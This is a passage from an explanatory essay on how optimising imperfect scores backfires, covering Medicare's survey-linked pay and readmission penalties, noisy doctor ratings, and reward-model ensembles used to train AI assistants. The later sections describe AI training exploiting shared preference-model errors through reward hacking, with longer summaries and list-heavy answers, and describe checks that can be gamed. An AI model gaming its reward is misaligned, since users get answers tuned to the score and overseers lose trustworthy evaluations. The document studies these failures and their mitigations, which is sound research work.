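The score rises throughout, but the benefit rises at first and then falls below its starting level, so early results would make the score look like a good target. Adding diversity to the score raises the final benefit from 14.1 to 17.3, but that is below the best possible 20, and wellbeing still ends at zero.

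Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a fixed score that leaves out something of value eventually reduces total benefit without limit, whichever things the score counts. The optimiser must push the score as far as it will go, and at least one of the things left out must be able to fall very low. Any sufficiently large change to the world must also be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last. The theorem does not establish how soon total benefit starts to fall. A hospital manager with a small bonus may never get past the stage where everything improves, whereas a company training an AI system can push much further.

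### Hospital pay and the pain questions

Medicare has based part of its payments to American hospitals on a patient survey since October 2012. The survey's original questions included how often staff had controlled the patient's pain well and how often they had done everything they could to help with it, according to the U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' charity. Doctors' groups and members of Congress feared that linking payment to these questions encouraged hospitals to give out opioids, which can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic* recalled that everybody "tried to focus everything on patient satisfaction".

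CMS (2016), the agency that runs Medicare, announced that it would stop counting the pain questions towards payment, so that clinicians would feel no financial pressure to overprescribe. It also said there was "no empirical evidence" that counting them had led to overprescribing. The change applied to payments from the 2018 financial year, according to the AAMC, an association of American medical colleges. In a question-and-answer session earlier in 2016, the Quality Reporting Center (2016), a contractor that supports the programme, called the effect of the pain questions on a hospital's total payment negligible.

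Several studies have found no link between opioid prescribing and satisfaction scores. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores* describes a study by Jay Lee and colleagues of more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014. The amount of opioids patients collected in the month after going home was unrelated to pain scores. Michigan OPEN's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment* concludes that clinicians can prescribe fewer opioids without lowering satisfaction or their hospital's income. That may be true, but the survey asked about pain during the hospital stay, which tablets taken at home could hardly have affected.

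Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, studied a New York hospital group that limited opioids after keyhole hip surgery. The average prescription fell by 56%, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Patients rated their pain control at 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 afterwards. Only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the change, and nearly all the ratings were close to the maximum, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

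*Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* covered 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Patients who were prescribed opioids and those who weren't gave their pain treatment the same median rating, 90 out of 100, but those prescribed opioids spent about 1.5 times as much of the week after discharge in severe pain. Doctors probably gave opioids to the people they expected to suffer most, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between the groups. The equal ratings show that satisfaction with pain treatment can be only loosely related to pain.

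These studies test whether opioids raise satisfaction scores, but doctors might prescribe more opioids just because they believe that opioids raise scores. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey in which half of emergency doctors thought patients given opioids were more satisfied. *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout* (Schneider, Ehsanian and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of 107 physicians who treat spine pain felt pressure to emphasise satisfaction scores, and 15% thought the scores accurately reflected the quality of their care. Physicians who dislike the scores may have been more likely to answer. To learn whether payment changed prescribing, a researcher would need to compare hospitals whose payment depended on the pain questions with similar hospitals whose payment did not.

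The replacement questions asked how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Hospitals can do well on these without their doctors prescribing anything, which removes the feared incentive to prescribe, but they can also do well while leaving patients in pain.

### When the score is mostly noise

A target can also reward or punish people for luck. The Quality Reporting Center advises against using the survey to compare wards or individual staff, because small samples are unreliable and the survey was designed to compare hospitals. Some employers still judge individual doctors by similar surveys.

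Sharp, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *What Are We Measuring?*, compared the ratings of 13 emergency doctors who each worked at two hospitals. Patients rated their care 4.65 out of 5 at the smaller hospital, where they waited 18 minutes on average to see a doctor, and 4.30 at the larger one, where they waited 76. The doctors' rankings at the two hospitals were almost uncorrelated (about −0.01, calculated from the published rankings). One doctor ranked third at one hospital and twelfth at the other. Each doctor had only a few dozen ratings at each hospital, so chance may have hidden real differences in skill. A bonus based on these rankings would have gone to different doctors at each hospital.

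Paying people by score can still make them try harder. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives on Physicians’ Effort and Patient Satisfaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a Chinese hospital that rewarded departments scoring above 97 out of 100 and fined those scoring below 96, by up to 5% of doctors' average income. Satisfaction rose by 2.8 points more in internal medicine and obstetrics than in dentistry and dermatology, where doctors' pay already depended more on attracting patients. Patients also reported more thorough examinations and better explanations.

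The gain appeared only around the months when the hospital paid out. Yu and colleagues attribute it to real effort, but the evidence of effort came from the same telephone interviews as the satisfaction scores, and a patient who is pleased overall may answer both sets of questions favourably. The study covered one hospital and did not measure anyone's health.

### Penalties for readmissions

A pleasant manner has less effect on an objective outcome than on a satisfaction score, but a hospital can still improve the outcome figure without improving care. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where unusually many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge, at first after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department when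 they need to be admitted, which may harm them.

Readmissions fell, and researchers disagree about whether deaths rose. Wadhera and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2018 that, after the programme began, more heart failure and pneumonia patients died within 30 days of leaving hospital. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, which would fit with hospitals turning away people who needed care. But deaths within 45 days of admission, which include deaths in hospital, had no significant link with the programme. Some patients who would once have died in hospital may instead have died at home or in a hospice.

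In the same year, Khera and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that deaths after discharge had already been rising for some of these conditions before the programme, and they found no change in the trend that they could attribute to it. The dispute is hard to resolve because Medicare introduced the penalties nationwide, without randomly exempting some hospitals for comparison.

### Panels of preference models

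Training an AI assistant on a preference model creates the same problem faster, because training searches through huge numbers of answers and finds those that the model overrates. One remedy is to use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several preference models. A trick that raises one model's score may not raise the others', so the ensemble is rather like a sum of several checks.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 preference models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but two of them often disagreed about which of 16 new answers was best. The researchers then had panels of five models choose summaries, and used a larger preference model to compare the chosen summaries with the original assistant's.

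| Who chose the summary | Share judged better than the original assistant's |
|---|---|
| One preference model | 85.3% |
| Five built on the same language model | 87.3% |
| Five built on separately trained language models | 90.0% |

However, the models on a panel shared some mistakes. About 8% of the answers in the human ratings for a chat assistant were lists, but after training on a panel's scores, roughly half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy, though, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has less to get wrong. Every model on the panel rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores could not correct them.

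*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that panels of reward models almost always beat a single model. In reinforcement learning, however, removing overoptimization completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the assistant's original behaviour. That experiment used artificial ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings and found that flaws survived even in the best panels.

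Later work has explained the limit without removing it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that all the models on a panel may make the same errors about answers unlike any in their training data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the overlap. If J judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

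J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.56 = 1.8.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose two judges both give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or both judges may have overrated an answer that deserves a 5. The judges agree exactly in either case, so only evidence from outside the panel can show which is true.

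In one experiment, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems with known answers. At least one answer was right for 37% of the 120 test problems, but a panel of five judges picked a right one for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single judges (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Five other ways of choosing, including using the lowest score on the panel, were not detectably better than the plain average of the panel's scores. Only 3% of the model's answers were right, so the judges had an unusually difficult job.

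### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to monitor a check without including it in the reward. In the effort example, the organisation cannot use its existing check for this, because that check has to stay in the reward to keep the agent from going back to pleasing people. It needs a second check with different weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same human ratings as the panel was too generous, while a judge that had not seen those ratings detected more decline.

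Measuring something without rewarding it costs money and gives up a chance to improve it directly. The check also slowly becomes a target if the organisation uses it to decide what to launch. If a useless version has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, a company that keeps submitting useless versions has a 65% chance of getting one through within ten attempts. For AI answers, a good outside check may also be expensive or hard to find. Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers to certify their panel and estimated that they would need about 100,000. On open-ended questions, their two outside judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders (correlation −0.21).

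Minimum standards are another way to stop an agent from making up for a low score on one measure with a high score on the other. Suppose the organisation rewards the lower of the two scores, and each unit of gaming adds 2.5. An agent who helps scores 10 on both measures. The best alternative is to spend 6.25 units on pleasing and 3.75 on gaming, which scores 9.4 on both. The agent therefore does better by helping, which was not the case under the plain sum. The organisation does not need to find the right weights, but the remedy still fails once each unit of gaming adds more than 3.

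A fixed minimum is simpler. If the agent must reach 8 for satisfaction and then earns points for the check, its best plan is 8 units of help and 2 of gaming. A minimum of 10 would produce 10 units of help, but a minimum of 11 would push the agent back to spending some effort on pleasing, because 10 units of help cannot reach it. The minimum therefore has to be demanding but achievable, which is difficult when patients or customers differ. Using the lowest score also gives a single faulty measure more influence. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score on a panel was generally worse than averaging.

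Random audits let an organisation use a check that is too expensive to apply every time. When gaming adds 2.5 points per unit, it earns half a point more than help. If the organisation audits one unit in 20 and always detects gaming in those it audits, the penalty for each unit caught has to exceed 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, four times what the unit earned. Heavy penalties need reliable auditors, and experts disagree so often about borderline cases that an auditor could easily punish honest work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a related arrangement in which businesses leave gaps in a contract for a third party with better information to fill in later. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance exactly how the third party will decide.

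Rotating the measures gives only limited protection against gaming. If the organisation tosses a coin to decide whether satisfaction or the check will count, a unit of gaming earns 2.5 points half the time, or 1.25 on average, while a unit of help always earns 1. An agent who cares only about the average will choose gaming, as with the sum. A cautious agent may prefer to help because that point is certain. Rotation works better when nobody has yet learned to game the new measure, but the organisation then has to keep inventing and testing measures, and it can no longer compare this year with last.

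Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes to the score can guarantee improvement if the designer always counts the things that matter most at the time. The optimiser must also waste nothing and not change the world much between updates. Alternatively, the optimiser could hold everything outside the score constant. In the platform example, that would mean raising revenue and engagement without letting diversity or wellbeing fall. They note that this is hard in practice, since the designer may not be able to list everything that needs protecting.

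Some organisations can change the job instead of the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone on a steadier wage. A bank could pay one team by how quickly it processes transfers and keep its advisers on a salary. But customers would then deal with two people, and someone who notices a problem may no longer be responsible for fixing it. Organisations can also replace rewards with rules. A hospital that limits opioid prescriptions, as the one in New York did, does not have to rely on its scoring system to discourage them, though a rigid limit may leave some patients in pain.

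The last remedy is to optimise less. Afrin and Shihab show that the upper limit on how much the winning answer is overrated, on average, grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 32 raises that limit by about 41%. A smaller search is therefore safer, but it also misses good answers. Similarly, a penalty for moving away from the assistant's original behaviour discourages real improvements along with tricks, and Eisenstein and colleagues stress that it does not correct the preference model's errors.

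Developers could also stop training once a check outside the reward stops improving. In the platform example, the best time to stop is when the total benefit reaches 20. Developers couldn't identify that point from the score, but they could from a check that included diversity and wellbeing. They would use the check for only one decision in each training run, which puts far less pressure on it than using it to reward every answer.
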